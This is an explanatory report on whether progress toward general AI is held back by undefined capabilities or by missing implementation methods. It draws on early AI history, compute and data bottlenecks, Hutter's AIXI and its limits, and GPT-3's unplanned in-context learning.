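# The bottleneck in building general intelligence: knowing what abilities are needed or knowing how to produce them

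## The question and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of one system to match people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about what stands between current AI systems and that goal. Some think researchers can name the abilities they want but do not know how to produce them. Others think nobody has yet worked out which abilities general intelligence consists of. A third group thinks neither gap matters much, because models that grow larger and learn from more data pick up abilities that no one specified. The answer affects how a laboratory should use its money and staff, depending on whether it lacks methods, chips, or a clear idea of what it is trying to build.

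In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the field's founders McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men and two months to study how machines might use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow and small to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but said the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

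Turing (1950) had reached much the same view five years earlier. His test was the imitation game, in which a machine answers an interrogator's questions and tries to pass for a person. He thought existing machines were probably fast enough, and he would have been surprised if the game took more than a billion binary digits of storage. He considered the problem "mainly one of programming". At his own pace of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people could finish the job in fifty years, writing about a billion digits. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested programming a machine with the mind of a child and then educating it.

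John McCarthy, who was named first on the Dartmouth proposal, grew less sure that the task was well described. By the end of 1972 he held that researchers had not fully identified the main problems they would have to solve, and that at least one stroke of genius was still to come. McCarthy (2004), in the slides for a talk, said that computers a thousand times faster or bigger neural networks would not be enough, and that the field most likely needed "fundamental new ideas". He thought the wait might be five years or five hundred. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, reported that most of his colleagues also expected to need new ideas, and that the computers of thirty years before would have been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

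### Knowing what to build and knowing how

McCarthy's remarks contain two complaints, one about not knowing what the problems are and one about not knowing how to solve them. This report uses three terms to separate them. A capability is something a system can do, as shown by its performance on tasks. A capability idea is a description of an ability that a general system should have, precise enough to test. Implementation knowledge is knowing a method that reliably produces a given capability in a working system.

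The Dartmouth proposal contains an example of a capability idea without a usable method. It considers problems for which a machine can check mechanically whether a proposed answer is valid. One way to solve such a problem is to try every possible answer in order. The goal and the test are clear, but the procedure is far too inefficient. "Form abstractions" was only partly a capability idea in 1955, since the proposal says that some types of abstraction could be defined distinctly and others less so.

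The proposal also rests on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. This conjecture doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of knowledge. A description of the inner workings is already most of a program. But a capability idea needs only a description of the behaviour (winning at chess, say), which may be exact and still give no hint of how to build the player.

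The bottleneck is the input whose increase would speed progress most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses elasticities to model how AI systems might speed up AI research, and the same measure makes this definition exact. The elasticity of an output Y with respect to an input X is the percentage change in Y that follows from a one per cent change in X while all other inputs stay fixed, or ∂log Y / ∂log X. The bottleneck is the input with the highest elasticity, and it can change over time as elasticities change.

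### Two readings of "we lack the capabilities"

People often say that AI falls short of general intelligence because it lacks certain capabilities. This can mean that current systems cannot do the things on some list. McCarthy gave such a list in his 2004 slides: a human-level system must know how ordinary objects behave, understand that other agents have goals and fears, revise its own concepts without human help, observe its own mental state, and reason about what would have happened if events had gone differently. A list like this describes the gap but not its cause, so someone who agrees with every item can still blame missing methods, slow computers or poor data.

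The same words can also mean that nobody knows which abilities general intelligence requires. This competes with the implementation view because it implies that researchers could produce every ability they have listed and still not achieve general intelligence. McCarthy gave it some support in 2007 when he wrote that the cognitive sciences had not succeeded in determining exactly what the human abilities are. He also said that his own list of the branches of AI was surely missing some because no one had identified them yet.

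"We lack ideas" is also ambiguous, but it nearly always refers to methods. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, gave a typical example in the interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025. Sutskever said that research has several bottlenecks, among them ideas and "your ability to bring them to life", which might mean computing power or engineering. The ideas he goes on to mention are network designs and a way of training models to reason, so they concern how to produce abilities rather than which abilities are needed. McCarthy's "fundamental new ideas" are mostly about methods too, because he attributed poor programs to designers who did not understand the mechanisms a task requires.

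### How current systems learn

Most of the methods at issue train neural networks, which consist of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. Training adjusts the weights, which hold nearly everything the network learns. The network's architecture is the set of units and the way information passes between them, and it stays fixed during training.

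Training needs a learning rule, a procedure for changing the weights. The standard one relies on backpropagation, which works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how each weight contributed to it. The training program then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process many times.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. It does this first in pretraining, the largest stage of its training, using a very large body of writing. Sutskever told Patel that one great strength of pretraining is that nobody has to think hard about which data to use, because developers use all of it. The text contains much of what people do and think, and the model absorbs some of that by learning to predict it. After pretraining, developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve tasks.

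Reinforcement learning, which developers often use in that later training, works by trial and error. The model attempts a problem, sometimes over thousands of steps, and a grader scores the result. Training then makes the steps that led to a high score more likely. Turing described the principle in 1950: a reward should make the events just before it more likely to recur, and a punishment should make them less likely. He taught a simple machine this way, but thought his teaching too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also saw a drawback, which is that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments gets no more information than the number of those signals allows. In 2025, Sutskever made the related complaint that the method in its plain form teaches a model nothing until it has produced a complete solution.

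Implementation knowledge has two parts, principles and engineering. Principles are general methods, such as a learning rule. Engineering makes a principle work in a real system at a useful size, for instance by dividing the training of one network among many processors. Researchers can know a principle for decades without having the engineering to apply it.

### Computing power and data

Computing power is another candidate for the bottleneck, and the main evidence for it is the history of neural networks. Hooker (2020) recounts in *The Hardware Lottery* that researchers invented backpropagation in 1963, again in 1976 and again in 1988. In 1989 they combined it with convolutional networks, an architecture suited to images. By her count, wide acceptance took about three more decades. Ordinary processors held the work back because they move data to and from memory through a single channel,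 which is too slow for the large matrix multiplications in a deep network. Graphics processors, developed for video games and animation, do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to classify cats. A paper a year later solved the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

This history bears on McCarthy's claim that old computers were fast enough. Sutskever said that people in the 1990s had pretty good ideas but could not demonstrate them convincingly because computing power was the bottleneck. The two claims do not quite conflict. McCarthy was talking about a program that nobody has written, and success on a large computer cannot show that a better program would not have run on a small one. Sutskever was talking about the methods people actually had, and Hooker's history supports him on that.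 But Sutskever now considers computing power plentiful enough to test most new ideas, and points out that the experiments behind the transformer, the architecture of today's LLMs, used no more than 64 graphics processors from 2017.

Data may be scarce too. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short essay on thirty years of AI up to 2015, gives the dates of the algorithm and the dataset behind each of six well-known advances.

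| Advance | Year | Age of the algorithm | Age of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 years | same year |
| Watson wins at *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet nears human level at classifying objects | 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
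| DeepMind's system matches people at 29 Atari games | 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

On average the algorithm was about eighteen years old and the dataset less than three. The essay tentatively concludes that a shortage of good data limited the pace of progress more than a shortage of new algorithms did. The comparison is suggestive but leaves out a lot. Each system used a variant of the old algorithm, so the comparison misses whatever people had learned since about making it work. The essay also gives no dates for hardware.

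### Four questions about any ability

The same style of argument can compare all the candidates. For a given ability, one asks:

1. When did someone describe it?
2. When was there a test for it?
3. When did anyone know a working method?
4. When was there enough computing power?

The likely bottleneck for an ability is whichever came last: a description of it, a test for it, or a method for producing it. If the ability is still missing, whichever of the three is also missing suggests the obstacle. Late descriptions and tests would favour the view that the field does not know which abilities are needed, while a late method would favour the view that the difficulty is implementation.

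Recognising objects in pictures is an example. The goal was old. According to the Edge essay, two founders of AI expected in 1967 to solve computer vision in a summer. The convolutional network dates from the 1980s. ImageNet, a collection of about 1.5 million labelled images in 1,000 categories, appeared around 2010, and researchers were starting to use graphics processors for neural networks in the same period. The description of the ability clearly did not come last, but it is harder to say what did, because the Edge essay credits the images and Hooker credits the processors for largely the same success. ImageNet is also hard to classify, because networks learned from it and researchers used it to test them.

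### How far the dates can be trusted

A reader who knows what later worked can find it in a vague phrase from 1955, even though nobody at the time could have learned from that phrase what to build or how to check it. So the date of a test matters as well as the date of a description. Knowing what worked also makes the alternatives easy to overlook. Hooker notes how hard it is to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and the same difficulty applies to every other input.

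The cases are few, and most of them are successes. A more troublesome bias is that we can only date an ability that somebody has named, so an ability missing from everyone's list never becomes a case. The method therefore favours the implementation view, and a run of cases in which the description came early is weaker evidence for that view than it seems.

The most serious difficulty is that inputs can replace one another. Chess programs reached grandmaster level, as McCarthy complained, by substituting huge amounts of computation for an understanding of how people play. When such substitution is possible, the last input to arrive completed the route people happened to take, but another route may not have required it. Hooker assumes instead that a breakthrough needs several things at once and fails if any one of them is missing. Cunningham and colleagues make the general point that whether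 an input can become a bottleneck is determined by how much the inputs depend on one another.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this for AI research. They suppose that researchers' labour L and research computing power K combine into effective research effort F as follows:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ sets the relative weight of the two inputs and σ measures how easily one replaces the other. When σ is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is close to 0, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra computing power. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power as relative prices changed between 2014 and 2024.

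When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power directly, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means the two inputs are easy to substitute for each other. They then measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments need more computing power as models grow, and the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations of four companies, and they assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training, a ratio taken from a report about OpenAI in 2024. They do not claim to know which version is right, so the evidence does not settle whether the input that came last was indispensable.

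Method and computing power are just as hard to separate. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), extrapolating from its experiments, attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as computing power grows: the move from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. A researcher with a small computer could therefore have known either method and seen little reason to prefer it.

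## AIXI: a complete definition that cannot be computed

The four questions are easiest to answer for an ability that someone has described exactly. One of the most exact descriptions of general intelligence is AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. A single equation determines every action AIXI takes, but no computer can evaluate it.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) imagined having unlimited computing power. Perfect chess would become trivial, but driving a car would not, because even defining that problem properly is hard, let alone writing a program for it. He concluded that nobody had yet defined the AI problem well, so he started with the goal rather than its implementation and offered AIXI as a definition.

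### Scoring an agent across all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used the theory behind AIXI to measure intelligence. They boiled down many experts' definitions to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their framework the agent sends an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the two continue in turn. The goal enters only through the reward, so a game, a puzzle or an exam can each be an environment. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

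Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where

- π is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far;
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward;
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ;
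- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it on a chosen reference machine (an idealised computer that can run any program).

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of description. This is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low under this formula because it plays one complex game superbly and fails almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score lower than an agent that only keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions, because such a table helps in many simple environments.

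### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write its rule in one line:

a*_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{o_t r_t} … max_{a_{t+m}} Σ_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} [r_t + … + r_{t+m}] Σ_{q: U(q, a_1…a_{t+m}) = o_1r_1…o_{t+m}r_{t+m}} 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, t is the present step, and m is the number of further steps the agent looks ahead. U is the reference machine, q is a program for it, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program that would have produced the agent's past and would then produce a particular imagined future, with shorter programs given more weight. The square bracket adds up the rewards in that future. The alternating operations on the left go through the future step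 by step, summing over what the environment might return and maximizing over what the agent might do next. The argmax picks the action that leads to the largest total.

Suppose only two environments fit the past, one with a description of 3 bits and the other with a description of 5. Their raw weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which scale to 0.8 and 0.2 so that they add up to 1. Action A gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, while action B gives 0 in the first and 3 in the second. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for A and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for B, so AIXI chooses A. If A then gives no reward, the first environment no longer fits the past, and AIXI switches to B. Looking two steps ahead doesn't change the first choice. Either action reveals which environment AIXI is in, so the expected reward from the second step is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 whichever comes first, and the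 totals are 2.2 for A and 2.0 for B.

If the agent considers every computable environment, the squared errors in its predictions have an expected sum of at most K(μ) × ln 2 over its whole life, where μ is the true environment. Veness and colleagues give a proof of this, adapted from Hutter. For a 5-bit environment, the bound is about 3.5. However, it covers only predictions about the consequences of actions the agent actually takes.

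### Why nobody can run it

No program can calculate K in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that does a job, one must know what all the shorter programs do, but some of those run forever, and no general procedure can tell which. Even if K were available, planning would be infeasible. Two actions, eight possible combinations of observation and reward, and ten steps of lookahead give 16^10 possible futures, or about a trillion.

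In 2003, Hutter believed that a program could at least approach AIXI's choice by producing a series of answers that eventually settled on the right one. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that this is impossible in general. It is possible for an agent that accepts an expected reward within a small margin of the best.

The measure has the same problem, so it defines a capability exactly but is hard to test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter had suggested generating random programs as sample environments and weighting the agent's score on each. They also pointed to an existing related test, the C-Test, which replaces K with a computable quantity that counts running time as well as length. Test-takers continue sequences such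 as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). They only have to predict, not act, so the C-Test covers a small part of what the measure covers.

### What the computable versions cost

Hutter's remedy was AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long that take at most t steps per cycle. Each program must output an action and an estimate of its future reward. Before it starts, AIXItl goes through every proof up to a set length and keeps the programs proved never to overestimate their reward. In every cycle it runs all of these programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that, judged by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has such a proof. A program that acts well might still beat it if no proof within the set length shows how well that program acts.

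Each cycle takes on the order of 2^l × t steps. For 100-bit programs, 2^l is about 10^30. For Turing's imagined program of a billion bits, it has about 300 million digits. The initial search through proofs usually takes even more steps.

Veness and colleagues gave up the guarantee in order to build an agent that runs. For planning, they replaced the full search with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. For learning, they replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models that predict the next symbol from recent history, which they averaged over efficiently. They reported encouraging results on small games involving chance and hidden information, and described their agent as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI.

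Their result showed that the theory could lead to a practical algorithm, which had been in doubt. It did not show that the algorithm was general, because the guarantee on prediction holds only if the family of models includes a good model of the environment. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) extends the method so that designers can supply background knowledge in logical form. This helps the agent but requires the designers to know what is relevant.

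### Who chooses the weights

The length of a program depends on the language it's written in. If a different reference machine swapped the two lengths in the example above, the weights would swap too, and B would win by 2.4 to 0.2. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Legg and Hutter expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor too, provided the machines were simple.

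Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no such protection exists for an agent that acts. For any computable policy, such as predicting only every third bit correctly, there is an environment that looks normal while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward forever after the first departure from it. Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. AIXI then follows the policy, because any departure seems almost certain to end all reward. No observation ever reduces the environment's weight, because it looks just like a normal one as long as AIXI follows the policy. In the prediction example, AIXI keeps getting a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half.

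Requiring that the biased machine and an ordinary one can each imitate the other with a short program is unlikely to exclude such machines. If the agent follows the imposed behaviour whenever it expects more than 1 per cent of the maximum reward from doing so, the biased machine needs at most seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The ordinary machine also needs only a modest number of extra bits to imitate the biased one if the imposed behaviour is simple.

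The same construction undermines the measure, because an agent that does nothing can score almost the maximum under a suitable choice of weights. Leike and Hutter also showed that one standard proof of AIXI's optimality was empty. It established that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but this is true of every agent when the environments considered are all the computable ones. They concluded that AIXI is "a relative theory", whereas in 2003 Hutter had called the theory parameter-free and the agent the most intelligent unbiased one possible. AIXItl also depends on the weights, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a choice that prevents it from taking any action.

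One reply is to find a natural reference machine, but nobody has managed it. The other is to make the agent explore more, so that it tests its pessimistic beliefs. Leike and Hutter cite an agent called BayesExp whose average performance approaches the optimum whichever machine sets the weights, though it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends another form of exploration, Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a time as if it were the real one. Exploration helps an agent recover from bad weights, but it doesn't determine which weights the measure should use.

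*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects more directly. It supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the weights. This matters for the capability question because the weights determine which environments count, and different environments reward different abilities. Anyone who chooses the weights therefore indirectly chooses which abilities matter most.

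### An agent outside its world

In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are separate machines that exchange symbols but cannot reach each other's memory. A real machine is part of its environment, which can damage it or change its program. AIXI also considers only computable environments. Because AIXI itself is not computable, it cannot correctly model a world that contains another agent like itself.

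Hutter recognised part of this problem in 2003. A robot may work perfectly until its battery runs out and then stop for good, with no chance to learn from the mistake. He replied that such a robot needs some built-in abilities, as animals have reflexes. The reply is sensible, but someone then has to decide which abilities to build in, a decision the equation was supposed to make unnecessary.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) formally stated the alleged failures and proved that they occur, mainly for a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations and rewards. So Hutter now treats the separation of agent and world as a defect to study, and he and Wyeth also assess other variants meant to repair it.

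### Whether intelligence includes economy

Many definitions of intelligence mention limited time or computing power. Legg and Hutter considered such clauses "either superfluous, or wrong". If the limits are unavoidable in reality, the definition need not mention them. If a new kind of computer removed them, it would be strange to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. We also would not think a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a person because its brain was smaller. Chollet's rival definition instead centers on how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

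The argument about the rat is persuasive about what the word means, but less helpful to someone who wants to know what to build. Hutter gives the example of a message encrypted with a public key. AIXI can easily decrypt it because a short program can describe the decryption, even though that program would take impossibly long to factor the key. A real system has to judge which problems it can solve in time, what to remember, and when to stop thinking. Unlimited computing power removes the need for these abilities, so a definition that assumes it leaves them out.

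### How far the case supports the implementation view

AIXI shows that defining a goal exactly can be almost no help in reaching it. Hutter had the equation in 2000 and a computable method by 2003, but there is still no known way to remove the factor 2^l without losing generality. He said he had reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions", but admitted that he seemed to have moved the problem to a different level. On that account, the obstacle is implementation, specifically the lack of an efficient method, since no foreseeable increase in computing power would make AIXItl practical.

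The support is limited because the equation defines the best agent only after someone has chosen the weights, and only for an agent that is separate from its world and has unlimited time to think. Someone who believes the field does not know which abilities it needs can accept all of Hutter's mathematics and still argue that AIXI does not identify the disputed abilities, which are largely those a machine needs because it is part of the world and has limited time.

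## GPT-3: an ability that appeared without being designed

Hutter had an exact definition of general intelligence but no practical way to build it. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 is close to the opposite case. In 2020 its developers trained a very large network to predict text and found that it could learn tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Nobody had designed a part of the network for this ability, called in-context learning, and the training program scored the model only on its predictions.

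### What GPT-2 had already shown

Developers at the time usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means further training on thousands of labelled examples of that task. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2 and suggested that a model might learn many tasks without this step, because ordinary web pages already contain examples of them. For instance, a writer who quotes a French sentence often adds the English, so a model has to translate to predict the next words well.

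They also argued mathematically that a model that predicted all text as well as possible would translate as well as possible. A model trained on a translation dataset is scored on the words of the translation, given the original. A model trained to predict general text is scored on those words too whenever such a pair appears in a document, along with all the other words. The argument doesn't show whether real training gets anywhere near the best possible prediction. In preliminary experiments, large models did learn this way, but much more slowly than when trained directly on the task.

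Radford and colleagues trained four models, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on about 8 million web pages. The largest, GPT-2, scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a conversational reading test, matching or beating three of four comparison systems without using any of the test's 127,000 training examples. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy rose from 46 per cent for the smallest model to 63 per cent for the largest. But GPT-2's CoQA score was more than 35 points behind the best result of 2020, and it answered only 4 per cent of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, correctly.

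### The experiment of 2020

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested whether size would close the gap. Earlier work had shown that text prediction improves smoothly as models grow. Learning from a prompt, or in-context learning, draws on skills stored in the parameters, so they thought it plausible that this ability would grow strongly too. Finding it was not a complete surprise because they were looking for it, although they had no design for it.

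They trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, using nearly the same architecture as GPT-2. GPT-3 is the largest. Each model read 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They tested the models with an instruction and no examples ("zero-shot"), with one example ("one-shot"), and with as many as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). The weights stayed fixed during testing, so any benefit from the examples had to come from how the model processed the prompt. GPT-3's accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

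| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove symbols inserted between a word's letters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restore a word whose letters someone has rotated | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Word analogies from a college entrance exam | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Restore a reversed word | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In the first task, the model sees a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" and must answer "succession". Brown and colleagues invented the letter puzzles because such strings are unlikely to occur in ordinary text. Larger models also made better use of the examples in the prompt. On LAMBADA, presenting the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by ten.

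Model size made the sharpest difference in arithmetic. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80.2 per cent of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved only half of the two-digit problems and fewer than 10 per cent of any harder type. Memorisation explains little of this, because a search of the training data found only 17 of the test's 2,000 three-digit additions. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

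Other abilities did not appear. GPT-3 scored at chance when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and none of the eight models could reverse the letters of a word. Brown and colleagues also left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training.

### What a forecast of loss leaves out

The smooth trend behind the experiment is a scaling law. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts. For each token, one takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average. Kaplan and other OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that, as long as data and training time are not the limit, loss falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

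L(N) ∝ N^(−0.076)

Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.076), or roughly 9,000, times the parameters. A similar law relates loss to computing power, and the training runs for GPT-3 followed it for two more orders of magnitude with at most a slight departure.

GPT-3 has about 13.5 times as many parameters as the 13-billion model. According to the formula, this increase multiplies the loss by 0.82. It also raised accuracy on three-digit addition from below 10 per cent to 80 per cent, but the formula contains nothing specific to addition. Loss is an average over all text, and very little text consists of sums. If one token in 100,000 completes a calculation, a model could go from always failing at arithmetic to always succeeding while its loss hardly changed. The same fall in loss could equally come from better grammar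 or more factual knowledge.

Even knowing a model's exact pretraining loss may not be enough to tell what it can do. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) trained models on small artificial datasets in which each document has an underlying theme. In their account, a model learns from a prompt by inferring the theme that the prompt's examples share. Larger models learned from prompts better than smaller ones, even when their pretraining loss was the same.

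### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The jump in arithmetic is an example of what Wei and colleagues named an emergent ability in 2022. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their definition as performance on a task that stays at the level of random guessing until a model reaches some scale, and then rises well above it. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might be a mirage produced by how researchers score the tests.

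A test score can stay near zero and then rise sharply even when the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently, scores 0.5^5, or 3 per cent. At 80 per cent per digit it scores 33 per cent, and at 95 per cent it scores 77 per cent. All ten of the arithmetic tests for GPT-3 required an exact answer.

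*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this explanation on multiple-choice exams. It scored models at many points during training by accuracy and by two continuous measures, the probability a model gave to the correct option and the squared error of its probabilities. All three improved only after pretraining loss fell below a threshold. The paper therefore defines an emergent ability as one that models with lower loss have and models with higher loss lack. So the scoring explains some jumps but apparently not all of them.

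The dispute matters less than it might seem for the question of what the field lacks. Even if every ability improves smoothly on the right measure, a researcher can draw the curve for three-digit addition only after thinking of that ability, choosing a measure and testing several models. Researchers also can't detect a threshold in loss until some model has crossed it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, makes the related point that extrapolating from smaller models is a poor way to predict these abilities.

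The tests may also measure fewer separate abilities than they appear to. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes Lu and colleagues' argument that the supposedly emergent abilities are really in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. On that view, GPT-3 gained one general ability, and most of the tasks tested are uses of it.

### What had formed inside the network

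Researchers later found part of the mechanism. A transformer contains attention heads, components that let it draw on earlier tokens while it processes the current one. One kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever came next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example A B C A B. At the second B, the head attends to C, which followed the first B, and the model predicts C. The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that passes along information about each token's predecessor.

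*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads may account for most in-context learning. The evidence is strong for small models that contain only attention layers. The heads form abruptly during training, just as the model becomes much better at using its context, and removing them damages that ability. The paper measures the ability on a continuous scale, by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th, so test scoring does not explain the abruptness. For large models the evidence is mainly correlational, as the paper acknowledges. Predicting late tokens better than early ones is also very different from unscrambling words after seeing a hundred examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with a rival explanation, FV heads.

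Once induction heads had been named, theorists could study when they form. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified transformer the training time before an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. This is a prediction about when an ability appears, but it came five years after GPT-3 and covers only a minimal task. OpenAI could produce in-context learning years before anyone could explain how the network did it.

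### The Bitter Lesson

A year before GPT-3, Sutton (2019), a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that AI normally advances this way. He wrote that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes their programs. In chess, one of his examples, massive search beat attempts to encode an understanding of the game. In speech recognition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton's explanation is that researchers design for the computing power they have, but much more becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

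Sutton concluded that designers should build in only methods for discovering structure, above all search and learning, because the contents of minds are too complex to write down. Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, a reply published about a week later, observed that this view appealed to many newcomers to the field, who would rather add computing power than design specialised structures.

GPT-3 learned addition, translation and word puzzles from predicting text, which suggests that a laboratory needs neither a list of abilities nor a design for each one. Sutton's history supports doing without the designs, but gives little support for doing without the list, because everyone in his examples knew which ability they wanted: to win at chess or Go, to transcribe speech, or to recognise objects. GPT-3 is better evidence that the list is unnecessary, since nobody needed to specify three-digit addition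 before training. But Brown and colleagues had to think of testing addition afterwards to discover that the model could do it, and the same kind of testing showed that it could not reverse words.

### Separating computing power from better methods

The inference also assumes that most of the improvement came from computing power. To check this, researchers compare methods by their compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs a tenth of the computing power to reach the same loss as an old one, its gain is 10. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had given language models a gain of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which improvements made up that figure.

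They started with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. Using a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, they varied

- the activation function, which turns a unit's sum into its output;
- the way the network represents word order;
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers passing between layers within a manageable range;
- the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes of weight, and the schedule for the size of those changes.

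Almost every change improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a modern transformer, well below the factor of 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for improvements the experiments did not cover still left the total gain below a factor of 100.

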